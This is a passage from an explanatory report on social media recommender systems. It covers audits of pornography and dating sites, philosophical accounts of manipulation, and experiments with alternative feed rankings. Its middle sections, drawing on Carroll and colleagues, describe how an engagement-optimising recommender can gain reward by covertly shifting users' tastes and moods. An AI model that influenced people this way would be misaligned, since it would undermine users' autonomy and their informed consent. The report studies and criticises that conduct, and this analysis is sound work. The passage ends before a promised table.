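This explanation is plausible, since an app that learns from likes will tend to promote the photos that get them. But the researchers did not study the algorithms' effects in depth, and the men's accounts mostly describe how other users treated them. The men also aged nine years during the study, and some reported insults about their age. The interviews show that the men faced harsh body standards on the apps, but not how much ranking contributed.

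### What pornography sites show by default

Users of a pornography site, unlike those of a dating app, can act on a recommendation without anyone else's agreement. In *The platformization of gender and sexual identities*, Rama, Bainotti and colleagues (2022) audited Pornhub, then the leading site. They first loaded its homepage 600 times over two hours from Italy, without logging in. Each page showed 46 videos, but only 122 different ones appeared in total. Much of the page consisted of videos already popular in Italy, and showing them on the homepage would make them more popular still.

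In February 2021 the researchers collected homepages for ten accounts that gave different genders but all said they liked "girls". Three of the five sections showed every account the same videos. The other two varied with the account's declared gender, and one of them was missing for some accounts.

Pornhub's sign-up page treated pornography made for heterosexual men as the default. Women who said they liked women still got categories of heterosexual videos. The site sent men who said they liked only men to a separate gay section. Visitors to the main site had to open a menu to find that section, while the gay section had a visible link back to "straight". Pornhub steered people through these defaults before it had any data on what they watched.

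*Sexual violence as a sexual script in mainstream online pornography* (Vera-Gray, McGlynn and colleagues, 2021) examined what three large sites, Pornhub, XHamster and XVideos, showed first-time visitors in the United Kingdom. The researchers' software saved the sites' front pages every hour for six months in 2017 and 2018, in a way that kept the sites from adapting to it. One in eight of the 131,738 video titles described sexual violence.

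That figure depends on a broad definition, which covers sex between family members, secretly filmed material and coercion as well as physical assault. The researchers excluded titles that clearly described consensual bondage or domination. They point out that other studies of Pornhub put the share of videos with aggression between 12 and 35 percent, partly because their definitions differ. They also analysed titles, not the videos themselves. They counted each upload once, however long it stayed on the front page, so the figure is not the share of violent titles that a typical visitor sees.

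*Algorithms of arousal*, a Harvard bachelor's thesis (Toth-Rohonyi, 2025), used automated browsers with no viewing history to compare Pornhub's recommendations by performers' race. Videos featuring women of colour more often had tags or categories suggesting aggression. The racial gap was wider in search results, but aggressive labels were more common overall on the homepage. The difference could come from what studios produce, how uploaders label it or what the site promotes.

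### Whether recommendations change sexual tastes

These audits measured what the sites offered but not how it affected viewers. In *Males' Lived Experience with Self-Perceived Pornography Addiction*, though, men who considered themselves addicted said they had moved from mild material to videos that had once bored or disgusted them, and that they needed more extreme material to get the same arousal.

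Those men were trying to explain a problem they had, so their accounts can't show how common such changes are. *Crossing the Line*, a survey of people outside clinical settings, found a small amount of escalation in every type of content it asked about. It questioned people only once, and it calls for longitudinal research to test whether users really move along the paths it suggests. The interviews relied on memory. Neither study followed people as their tastes changed or compared people who got different recommendations.

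Even if escalation is real, recommenders may not be the cause. Viewers may get used to familiar material and look for something new on their own, or grow more willing to watch what already interested them. A system that learns from their clicks would then follow their tastes, although it could also speed up the change by offering more extreme videos before they searched for them.

Pornhub's homepage in 2021 had limited scope to steer individual viewers toward more extreme videos, because most of it was the same for everyone. The recommendations next to each video might have more influence, but Rama and colleagues mainly studied the homepage. Viewing records that separate searches from recommended videos would help show whether recommendations have this effect. If a man searches for a more extreme term each month, those searches are not recommendations, though a title he saw on the homepage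 may have given him the idea.

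## How to tell recommending from manipulating

Much of what feeds do is harder to classify than OkCupid's false match scores, which misled people about each other, or a video app that follows one bread recipe with another, which misleads nobody.

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts their accounts roughly into those that treat manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of force. Whether an ordinary feed manipulates its users constantly or hardly ever depends on which definition is used.

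### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking what was affecting their decision.

Some of these weaknesses, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, are common to most people, while others are specific to one person or moment. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could. Susser and colleagues would object to a psychiatrist advertising to people suspected of depression at the hours when they probably feel worst,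 but not to the same psychiatrist putting contact details on a health website.

This account explains much of the unease about feeds. Users see the posts but not the predictions used to select them, and once they are used to an app, they stop noticing it and pay attention only to what it shows. On this account, the bread video is not manipulative, since a viewer can easily guess why it appeared.

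The main objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in plain view. A father can manipulate his daughter openly by telling her he will be sick with worry if she goes to New York. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* adds two online cases. Zaire is an online marketer who knows exactly how targeting works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She tries to ignore them but begins to doubt whether she wants to stay childless. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radical accounts in her Twitter feed are trying to make her angry, but she still ends up resenting the left more than before.

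Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be secret, a trick would stop being manipulation as soon as its target saw through it, even though the trickster had done nothing differently. Governments might then decide to educate the public and leave the companies alone.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. They argue that once we know about an influence, we can allow for it in our decisions. That may be true of a clumsy car salesman's tactics, but Zaire knew all about the influence on her and it still worked. Secrecy seems to make manipulation easier but not to define it.

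### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these settings.

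On Noggle's account, tempting a man to break his fast is manipulative even if he knows what the tempter is doing. The same technique can be manipulative or innocent, depending on the direction in which it pushes someone. According to an old story, B. F. Skinner's students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle counts this conditioning as manipulation, but he counts it as therapy when a psychologist uses it to give a patient desires that match the patient's own judgement.

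It matters a great deal who decides what the ideal is. Noggle considers the target's own standards but instead chooses what the influencer believes would be ideal for the target. He compares this to lying, where a person who sincerely says something false is mistaken and not a liar. He also thinks people should be able to tell whether they are manipulating someone, which they might not be able to do if it depended on the other person's standards, since they may not know them.

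Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this kind of account influencer-centred. It implies that a sincere advertiser never manipulates, however irrational the appeal, which many readers find hard to accept. Noggle accepts this implication and adds that a sincere racist who stirs up fear isn't manipulating either, but may be doing something worse.

Defining manipulation by what the designer believes leaves a large loophole for recommender systems. In 2012, YouTube told video makers that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. If its engineers believed that, they were not manipulating anyone under this definition, however many viewers regretted the time they spent watching. An engineer would be manipulating viewers only if he thought the extra viewing was bad for them and built the system to increase it anyway. Outsiders learn what employees privately believed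 only from occasional leaks.

Judging manipulation by the user's own standards would suit feeds better. A woman whose feed keeps her up when she thinks she ought to be asleep is falling short of her own standards. Noggle worried that an influencer may not know those standards, but a platform that has asked her about them, or has received her taps on "not interested", can hardly claim not to know them.

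Noggle has since proposed a broader account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 2025. He defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can include acting against one's own better judgement. This is meant to cover pressure as well as trickery, but it isn't clear that people who give in to pressure are always acting against their better judgement. For example, a parent who gives in to a nagging child may be acting quite sensibly.

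### Indifference to reasons

By Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it will show that person any reasons for doing so. Even good arguments can be manipulative on this view. Klenk's example is a politician who uses them only because they happen to win votes.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renamed this the indifference view and replaced the manipulator's intention with the function of the influence. A subscription page that makes it hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, whatever its designers intended. Klenk applies the same reasoning to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system offers a video because it will probably keep someone watching, not because the recommendation would show the viewer a reason to watch.

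But the system picks the bread video in the same way as the extremist one. If both recommendations are manipulative, the word no longer separates bad recommendations from good ones. Klenk is willing to accept a broad definition, under which parents often manipulate small children and are often right to. But then we need a separate account of when manipulation is wrong, which is what most critics of feeds were asking about.

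Klenk concedes that the view could count too many things as manipulation, and that what revealing reasons involves still needs to be spelled out. One suggestion is to compare the method used with the one the influencer would have picked in order to reveal reasons. The two might differ little for the bread video, but would probably differ a lot for a post chosen because it will make the reader furious. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing, but the size of that difference may be more useful for judging feeds than a yes or no.

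### Reflective choice

In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He intends the definition to cover many cases, but not all. The first of his eight test cases is a platform whose software learns what each user clicks on, from tennis to the latest conspiracy theory, and builds a personal feed to maximise engagement. Some of its users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted.

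Under Sunstein's earlier wording, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), a statement or action could count as manipulative if it did not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for deliberation. The difference in wording matters for a feed. A clip of a dog falling off a sofa is suspect under the earlier version because it does not engage that capacity, even though it does not disrespect it.

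Klenk objected to the earlier version on roughly these grounds, since people often have good reasons to act without deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about non-rational influence in general. Dressing up for a job interview gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what the candidate is like on other days, but few people would call it manipulation.

The newer wording avoids the problem by relying on the vague word "respect", but it still gives designers some guidance. An app that plays the next clip automatically removes the moment when a viewer might have decided to stop, and an app that ignores her request for fewer political posts overrides a decision she has already made. Sunstein also separates defining manipulation from condemning it. He thinks a doctor could be right to manipulate a patient to prevent a serious illness.

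### Four things to measure

None of these definitions tells an engineer what to look for in a running system. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take the elements that philosophers' definitions have in common and ask how anyone could measure them. They settle on four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. (Carroll also worked on the trust-region penalty described earlier.)

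A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects. In a feed, the choice of post affects the user's mood, her mood affects how long she watches later posts, and that time counts towards the reward. A path therefore runs from the system's choice through her mood to its reward, which gives the system an incentive to influence her mood. If the reward counts only her response to the current post, the path through her later mood disappears.

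Anyone with access to the training set-up could draw such a diagram, but deciding what to put in it is hard, partly because it is unclear where a person's beliefs stop and her preferences begin. An incentive to manipulate also proves little by itself. The system may be too poorly trained to act on it, and a system with random settings could, by very bad luck, behave manipulatively without any incentive.

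Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask users whether the feed has changed them, but users may be wrong, and the question itself encourages them to say yes. A better measure might be how well users understand the system, which researchers could test by showing them two posts and asking which one their feed would rank higher, and why. Researchers would still have to decide which kind of ignorance counts, since a user may not know that software chooses the posts, what it is designed to maximise, or why it chose a particular post.

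Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They say that someone who knows about an influence is open to persuasion if she agrees to it and is being coerced if she does not. Zaire fits neither description, because she did not agree to have second thoughts about children and nobody was forcing her.

To measure harm, researchers have to compare what happened to someone with what would have happened otherwise. Random assignment helps, as in the 2012 Facebook experiment Sunstein recalls, in which people who saw fewer negative posts then wrote fewer of them. But researchers must still choose what to compare a feed with, which could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no app. The choice matters because the same feed might leave someone better informed than having no app would, but angrier than a chronological feed would.

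That choice involves values as well as facts. If people were going to become more polarised anyway, a feed that polarised them at the same rate would look harmless. Another approach is to list in advance the parts of a person's mind that a system should have no incentive to change, such as moods or political beliefs, but users, companies and political parties would write different lists.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use three of the four elements to define a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. They argue for protecting preferences as well as behaviour, because a change in what someone likes may have no visible effect until much later. Few outsiders could currently apply any of this to a real feed, because they would need access to the trained model. A company has little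 reason to grant that access for a study that might conclude it manipulates its users.

### Intent without a mind

The words "as if" are there because there is no settled way to treat intent. Susser and colleagues require intent for manipulation, as Noggle did in 1996, but a ranking model has no opinion about what is good for people and does not intend to lead them astray.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whatever increases engagement. It could easily arrive at a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Some philosophers would still call this manipulation, because they think manipulation needs no intent, while others would say it isn't. Others use the word in a looser sense, or fault the designers for taking too little care.

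Carroll and colleagues try to define intent in a way that could apply to software. In their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how that behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and does not relieve its designers of responsibility. One set of conditions they discuss, which Hal Ashton developed by drawing on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

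A long-horizon recommender that has learned to show intense videos meets most of these conditions. It could have shown something else, it records how long people watch afterwards, and longer viewing raises its reward. Foresight is harder to establish, because many such systems store only an estimate of the total reward that will follow each choice. The estimate for an intense video may be high because long sessions tended to follow such videos in the past. The system need not represent changes in a person's tastes, so it can gain reward from those changes without foreseeing them in any ordinary sense.

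Testing how a recommender behaves avoids the question of what it represents. Carroll and colleagues mention the idea that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Engineers could retrain the recommender on simulated users whose tastes never change. If the retrained version stops showing intense videos, the original was showing them for their effect on people's tastes, but if it still shows them, the videos were probably just popular.

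It may be simpler to look at the intentions of the people in charge than to settle what the software intended. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get others to do something and be reckless about how. That describes managers who test twenty versions of a feed to find the one that keeps people on it longest, launch it and choose not to ask why it worked.

### Education and friendship

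Changing someone's tastes can't be manipulation in itself. A music teacher tries to change what her pupils enjoy, and someone whose friend takes him climbing may be planning his holidays around it two years later. Software can also influence people in useful ways. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe, and it is only useful if it does. It would still count as manipulative if all intentional influence by AI systems did, which, according to Carroll and colleagues, some researchers have suggested as a precaution.

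A pupil usually knows that her teacher wants to change her taste, and she can argue back. A friend who talks someone into climbing has to live with the results, since he will be on the other end of the rope. A feed doesn't explain what it is doing, and the system processes a user's objection only as one more signal. These are differences of degree, though, since small children don't choose to go to school and friends also talk each other into smoking.

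In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that only users can tell us which changes to their preferences are welcome. Meta-preferences are preferences about preferences, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires.

One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, because disliking them rules out many dishes. A cooking app that gradually changed this taste would help the researcher. An app that stopped showing mushroom recipes because the researcher skipped them would reinforce a taste the researcher wants to lose. This is a good argument against any rule that just keeps people as they were.

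### Asking people afterwards, and beforehand

If users are the judges, someone has to decide when to ask them. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility of asking users after a change has happened whether they approve of it. This takes little effort and would identify the changes that people regret.

Asking users whether they approve of how a feed has changed them would miss the most successful manipulation. A man might believe in January that people should hear both sides and that an hour of angry videos is an hour wasted. His feed shows him angry videos anyway, and by June he thinks that calm people are complacent and that he now sees things as they are. If asked in June, he would fully approve of the change, because the feed has changed both what he wants and the standard by which he judges it.

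The same would be true of the user in the two-state example, who by the end prefers intense videos. This test detects manipulation only when people's habits have changed and their values have not yet changed to match. A company that trained its system to maximise the approval users give afterwards would make things worse, because the system would then be rewarded for changing people's standards too.

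We can't ignore a person's approval of a change in their tastes just because it rests on standards they gained through that change. Someone who has learned to love opera also judges the change by standards she didn't have before.

Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, at least if the feed hasn't already been influencing them for years. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. Ashton and Franklin go further, suggesting that if a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone, it could ask for consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they are about to see.

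No recommender can predict the effect of a single video well enough to tell users what they would be agreeing to, and nobody would put up with a consent form before each one. People also can't consent to effects they can't imagine. Some users would refuse changes that would be good for them, and some would ask for changes that would harm other people, such as being made to hate a minority more. Platforms have a conflict of interest too, because a user who asks to be limited to twenty minutes a day would see fewer advertisements.

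The third proposal is to ask people how they want their preferences to change. Ashton and Franklin call these wishes preference-change preferences. A woman may be glad to change her mind because of an argument, a trip abroad or a dish she tried at a friend's house, but object to changing it because an app has detected that she watches more when she is lonely. She can have a view about how her preferences change without knowing what they will become, and a platform could ask her once instead of before every video.

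This seems the most promising of the three, but it works only if the company tells her truthfully what its system does. Ashton and Franklin also point out that a recommender could first change her meta-preferences and then change her preferences with her full consent. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary likes and dislikes, but they say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them.

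The tests work better together. In June, the company could show the man his answers from January, explain how it chose his videos, and ask him again. If he is dismayed, the company has exposed a bad change. If he still approves, that is stronger evidence than his first answer, but it doesn't prove the change was good, because a man who had been changed thoroughly enough would approve even then.

### Six cases

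The definitions are easier to compare on particular cases:

- **Cooking:** A man watches three bread videos, and the app shows him a fourth.
- **Outrage:** A woman has asked for fewer angry political posts. She keeps getting them because she keeps replying to them.
- **Scrolling:** The feed has no end, and each clip starts by itself.
- **Shifted tastes:** A long-horizon system has learned that showing people intense videos makes them watch more later on.
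- **Tilt:** A feed favours one party because that party's posts get more replies, and nobody planned it.
- **False score:** A dating site tells two badly matched people that they are a 90 percent match.

The verdicts in the table are this report's inferences from the definitions, except in the indifference column, where Klenk has applied the view directly to engagement-based recommenders. The column on leading astray uses Noggle's 1996 account.

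| Case | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Indifference to reasons | Reflective choice | Four dimensions | Would the user approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | No | No | Yes | No | Incentive, but little covertness or harm | Yes, before and after |
| Outrage | Yes, if the company knows | Only if staff think the anger is bad for her | Yes | Yes | Incentive, some covertness, and harm by her own account | Not before |
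| Scrolling | Disputed, as the design is visible | Only if designers think people ought to stop | Yes | Probably | Incentive and intent, little covertness, harm to some | Many would not |
| Shifted tastes | Only if software can intend | Only if staff mean it to happen | Yes | Yes | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm depends on the comparison | Perhaps not before, but yes after |
| Tilt | No | No | Yes for engagement, no for politics | Unclear | Covert, with no incentive to tilt; harm disputed | Depends on their politics |
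| False score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intent and covertness; harm unknown | Many would not |

The false score counts as manipulation under all four philosophical accounts, and it is about as clear a case as there is, since the site said something it knew to be untrue. Yet it may be among the less serious cases, because its only known result was some extra messages. Public arguments about feeds often confuse how clearly something is manipulation with how much it matters.

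The cases of shifted tastes and political tilt look alike because in both the staff never meant to change anyone. The difference is whether changing people raises the system's score. The change in people's tastes produces the extra viewing that the system is rewarded for, whereas in the political case replies raise the score whether or not any reader's politics change. If people who moved to the right also spent more time on the app, and the system were optimising over months, the change in their politics would affect the score too, and the tilt would become a case of shifted tastes.

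A ranking that favours one political side can be unfair, or bad for a democracy, without being manipulative. What the company knows also matters. After Twitter's own researchers reported in 2021 that its ranking favoured right-wing parties, the company could not claim to be unaware of the effect. On Baron's view, leaving a known side effect in place begins to look reckless, even though it isn't the same as intending it.

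Accounts of manipulation disagree about endless scrolling, which tempts people openly. The design is not secret, so it is hard to call it hidden influence, although people who use it every night may stop noticing it. Noggle thinks open temptation can be manipulative, but only if the tempter believes the other person ought to resist. Whether endless scrolling is manipulative may also differ between users, since only some of them want to stop.

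The outrage case is the strongest charge against an ordinary feed because the woman has said what she wants, so the charge needs no theory about hidden motives. Whether her request makes any difference depends on weights that the company chose. Under the weights that X published in August 2026, a 10 percent chance that she will reply adds 0.5 to a post's score, and a 1 percent chance that she will mark it "not interested" subtracts 0.43. The net score of 0.07 ranks the post above a friend's photo that she has a 10 percent chance of liking, which scores 0.05. If her past complaints raised the "not interested" prediction to 3 percent, the post would lose 1.29 and rank below the photo.

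A company could therefore honour her request, or fail to, without changing any rule about politics or anger. If it has recorded her complaint but its formula gives her replies more weight, the company has decided to put her reactions to provocation ahead of her request.

### What users agree to

Platforms have a fair answer to some of this. People install TikTok knowing that it will choose videos for them, and that is largely why they install it. Nobody makes them open it, and they can delete it in a few seconds.

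Several philosophers give this defence some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation does not take away a person's choice, and usually depends on her making one. Buss also thinks much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips later gathered evidence that advertising's critics greatly overestimate its power. Many of the experiments on political opinion found small effects or none, which is a reason to take this claim seriously.

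*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that online manipulation deprives people of autonomy has to show it by testing. Judging whether other people's choices are real also risks snobbery, because people more readily doubt the choice to spend an hour on wrestling clips than an hour on opera.

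Every feed has to put posts in some order, so some influence is unavoidable, but this is a weaker defence because it does not excuse manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

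The main reply to the defence from choice is that users may not know enough about what they are choosing. Someone who knows that her feed is personalised may not know that it has learned to show her certain videos late at night. Agreeing to let an app find things she would like doesn't mean agreeing to let it change what she likes. And as Zaire's case suggests, knowing more doesn't always help. Susser and colleagues say that telling people they are the target of manipulation is not enough to cancel its effects.

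Habit weakens the defence further, because someone opening an app for the fortieth time in a day is barely choosing to. Many of the people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set themselves time limits instead of leaving, which suggests they were not content with how the apps held their attention.

Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. Someone who watches bread videos can turn to cookbooks or a dozen other apps, but a woman whose sports club arranges everything in a Facebook group would lose the group along with the feed. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when people have to rely on one recommender for their options, it may be exerting coercive power over them if it hides some of those options to serve its own objective.

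The defence is therefore most convincing where people can turn off the ranking and keep everything else. X's users could do that in 2023 by switching to the chronological feed, although that feed still included accounts they had followed because of the algorithm.

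## Other ways to rank a feed, and what users can control

A feed with the ranking switched off is still biased, because chronological order favours whoever posts most. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts. Five post twenty times a day, and the other 45 post every second day. The five produce 100 posts a day and the rest about 22, so a tenth of the accounts she follows fill about four-fifths of her feed. In the 2020 Meta experiment, chronological order also showed people more content from untrustworthy sources. Gauthier and colleagues found that chronological order on X kept showing people the accounts they had followed because of the algorithm.

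The alternatives either change what the ranking aims at or let users decide part of it.

### Adding survey answers to the score

In January 2026, Meta described how it had added survey answers to the ranking of Facebook Reels. Each day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks the viewer one question about a video they have just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

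Most viewers never rate most videos in the survey, so Meta trains a small model to predict the missing ratings. The model takes the main ranking system's predictions of likes, shares and other actions, along with facts about the viewer and the video, and learns which combinations go with high ratings. For instance, if people tend to give low ratings to videos they were likely to finish but unlikely to share, the model can predict low ratings for similar videos, even for people who have never seen the survey. The predicted rating is then added to the inputs for the ranking score, so videos with a high prediction get a modest boost and those with a low one move down.

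Meta previously used simple rules to guess people's interests from their behaviour. Viewers confirmed 48.3 percent of the matches those rules identified. The new model raised this figure, called precision, to 63.2 percent. It also found 66.1 percent of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4 percent.

Meta reports that overall accuracy rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent. Together with the figures above, this implies that viewers counted about 39 percent of the surveyed videos as matches. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61 percent of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. The new model is clearly more accurate than that, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

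Meta tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ones fell by 6.84 percent, and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. So at least some of the old ranking's errors were bad for both viewers and Meta.

But the question covers only whether a video matches a person's interests. The woman who watches renovation clips at eleven at night could truthfully rate every one a 5 and still wish she were asleep. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, clips that match her interests better may also be more moreish. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, treats questionnaire answers as a direct reflection of users' true satisfaction, but no single question measures satisfaction that directly. Meta also lists bias in who receives and answers the survey as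 a remaining problem.

### A question chosen because it predicts return visits

A company that uses surveys also has to choose what to ask. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, compared three questions that a large social media platform put to its users in 18 countries. The new one asked how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers then tested how well a model could predict whether someone would return the next day, with and without each answer:

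| Information the model had | Answers collected | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | – | 78.0% |
| Plus "likely to return for more like this" | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 76,263 | 78.0% |

Asking someone once whether a video was worth their time added nothing to what the platform could already predict from behaviour about whether they would return. Worthwhile videos may still bring people back. It is not very surprising that a question about returning is the best predictor of returning.

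The researchers trained a model to predict the new answer for every viewer and video. A video's score rises if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76 percent, falls if it is below 38 percent, and otherwise stays the same. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, while reports of bad content fell by 1.36 percent and taps on "not interested" by 2.6 percent.

Those last two results are the best argument that the survey benefits users, since people complained less about what they saw. The question also lets a dissatisfied viewer say that she won't come back.

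However, saying that you are likely to return is a forecast, and people can forecast a habit they dislike. Suppose a man thinks a betting video wasted his time but knows he will be back for more. A ranking based on "worth your time" would move such videos down, while one based on the new question would move them up. Answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so they shared only about 40 percent of their variation, and there could be many cases like his.

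Selecting a survey for retention favours questions whose answers agree with return visits, so the survey serves users as far as their interests match the platform's and is least useful where they differ. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that a two-week test and next-day returns do not establish any longer-run value to users. A platform could investigate that value by continuing to ask whether videos were worth people's time and examining the videos where those answers disagree with the selected survey's.

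### Turning down the loudest accounts

Other researchers have tried to reduce hostility directly. For an experiment published in Nature in 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues recruited 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. They randomly gave each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one used a method the team calls "diversified extremity", which gives less weight to the accounts that post most.

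According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed showed people more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, roughly 37 percent more before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3 percent. People with the engagement feed also came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

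The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This is good evidence that a calmer feed doesn't have to be duller.

It is less clear why the feed worked. Northwestern University describes a design that also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Brady says in Kellogg Insight that the team made no top-down decision about content and only evened out how much each user was heard. If the university's description is right, some of the fall in toxicity came from selecting against toxic posts. The two accounts also contradict each other on whether people with the engagement feed overestimated or underestimated their network's tolerance of toxic posts.

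Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers wrote the engagement ranking themselves, so the percentages may not carry over to X or Facebook. The design's advantage is that the team knew exactly how all three feeds worked, which outsiders never know on the large platforms.

### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on different sides approve of. Suppose half of a feed's users are Democrats and half are Republicans. One post would get a like from 30 percent of Democrats and 2 percent of Republicans, and another from 12 percent of each. Ranking by likes puts the first post on top, since 16 percent of all users would like it. A simple bridging formula might score each post by the percentage of likes in the less enthusiastic group, which puts the second post on top with a score of 12 to the first post's 2.

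The largest field test of this and related ideas is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either left the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 American desktop users unchanged or altered them in one of five ways. One version, Diverse Approval, replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would value. Two others moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. Of the remaining two, one added news from 95 credible sources and the other added posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties.

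Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because people became cooler towards their own side. That would undo about two and a half years of the average increase in the US, and it is close to the effect Piccardi and colleagues got in ten days by moving hostile posts down on X.

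Only two versions had a significant effect by themselves: adding news, and moving constructive posts up while moving outrage down. Diverse Approval, the version closest to bridging in the strict sense, did not. The study found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

Stray and colleagues also measured how the alternative rankings affected time spent on each platform. Compared with people who saw the usual ranking, users spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's usual ranking therefore does not seem to maximise the time desktop users spend there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got extra news or stereotype-breaking posts. The researchers suggest that those posts may have been unpleasant or may have displaced ones that people valued.

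These effects are small, and the extension could not re-rank feeds in the phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. If a platform ranked everyone's feed this way, politicians and publishers might also start writing to appeal to both sides, much as some of them turned negative after Facebook's 2018 change.

Bridging can hide real disagreement. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a set of four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform, bridging reduced moral and emotional political posts, but it also led people to underestimate how common some of them were. People can also agree more without becoming more accurate. In an experiment reported in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, while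 a different ranking improved their judgements of fact. And a small group with an unpopular complaint may never win the approval of the people it is complaining about, even if the complaint is justified.

The participants in these experiments had consented to take part. A platform that reordered everyone's feed to make them feel warmer towards their opponents would be trying to change people's attitudes without their knowledge, even if most would welcome the result. Letting users choose the ranking avoids this, if the controls work.

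### What the "not interested" button does

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They first simulated an interest in one topic by having an account watch every video about it. They then copied its viewing history to several new accounts, so that all of them started from the same point and any later differences came from how each account behaved.

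In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them were shown more: 30.5 percent of their next 200 videos were about cooking, compared with 16 percent for accounts that skipped them. For accounts that marked each one "not interested", the share was 4.75 percent, about the same as for an account with no history. These accounts had watched each cooking video in full before rejecting it, so marking a video "not interested" outweighed watching it.

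The researchers then ran the experiment five times for each of three topics. In a final stage, some accounts stopped rejecting the topic and started watching it again. The last two columns count the runs in which those accounts got significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it:

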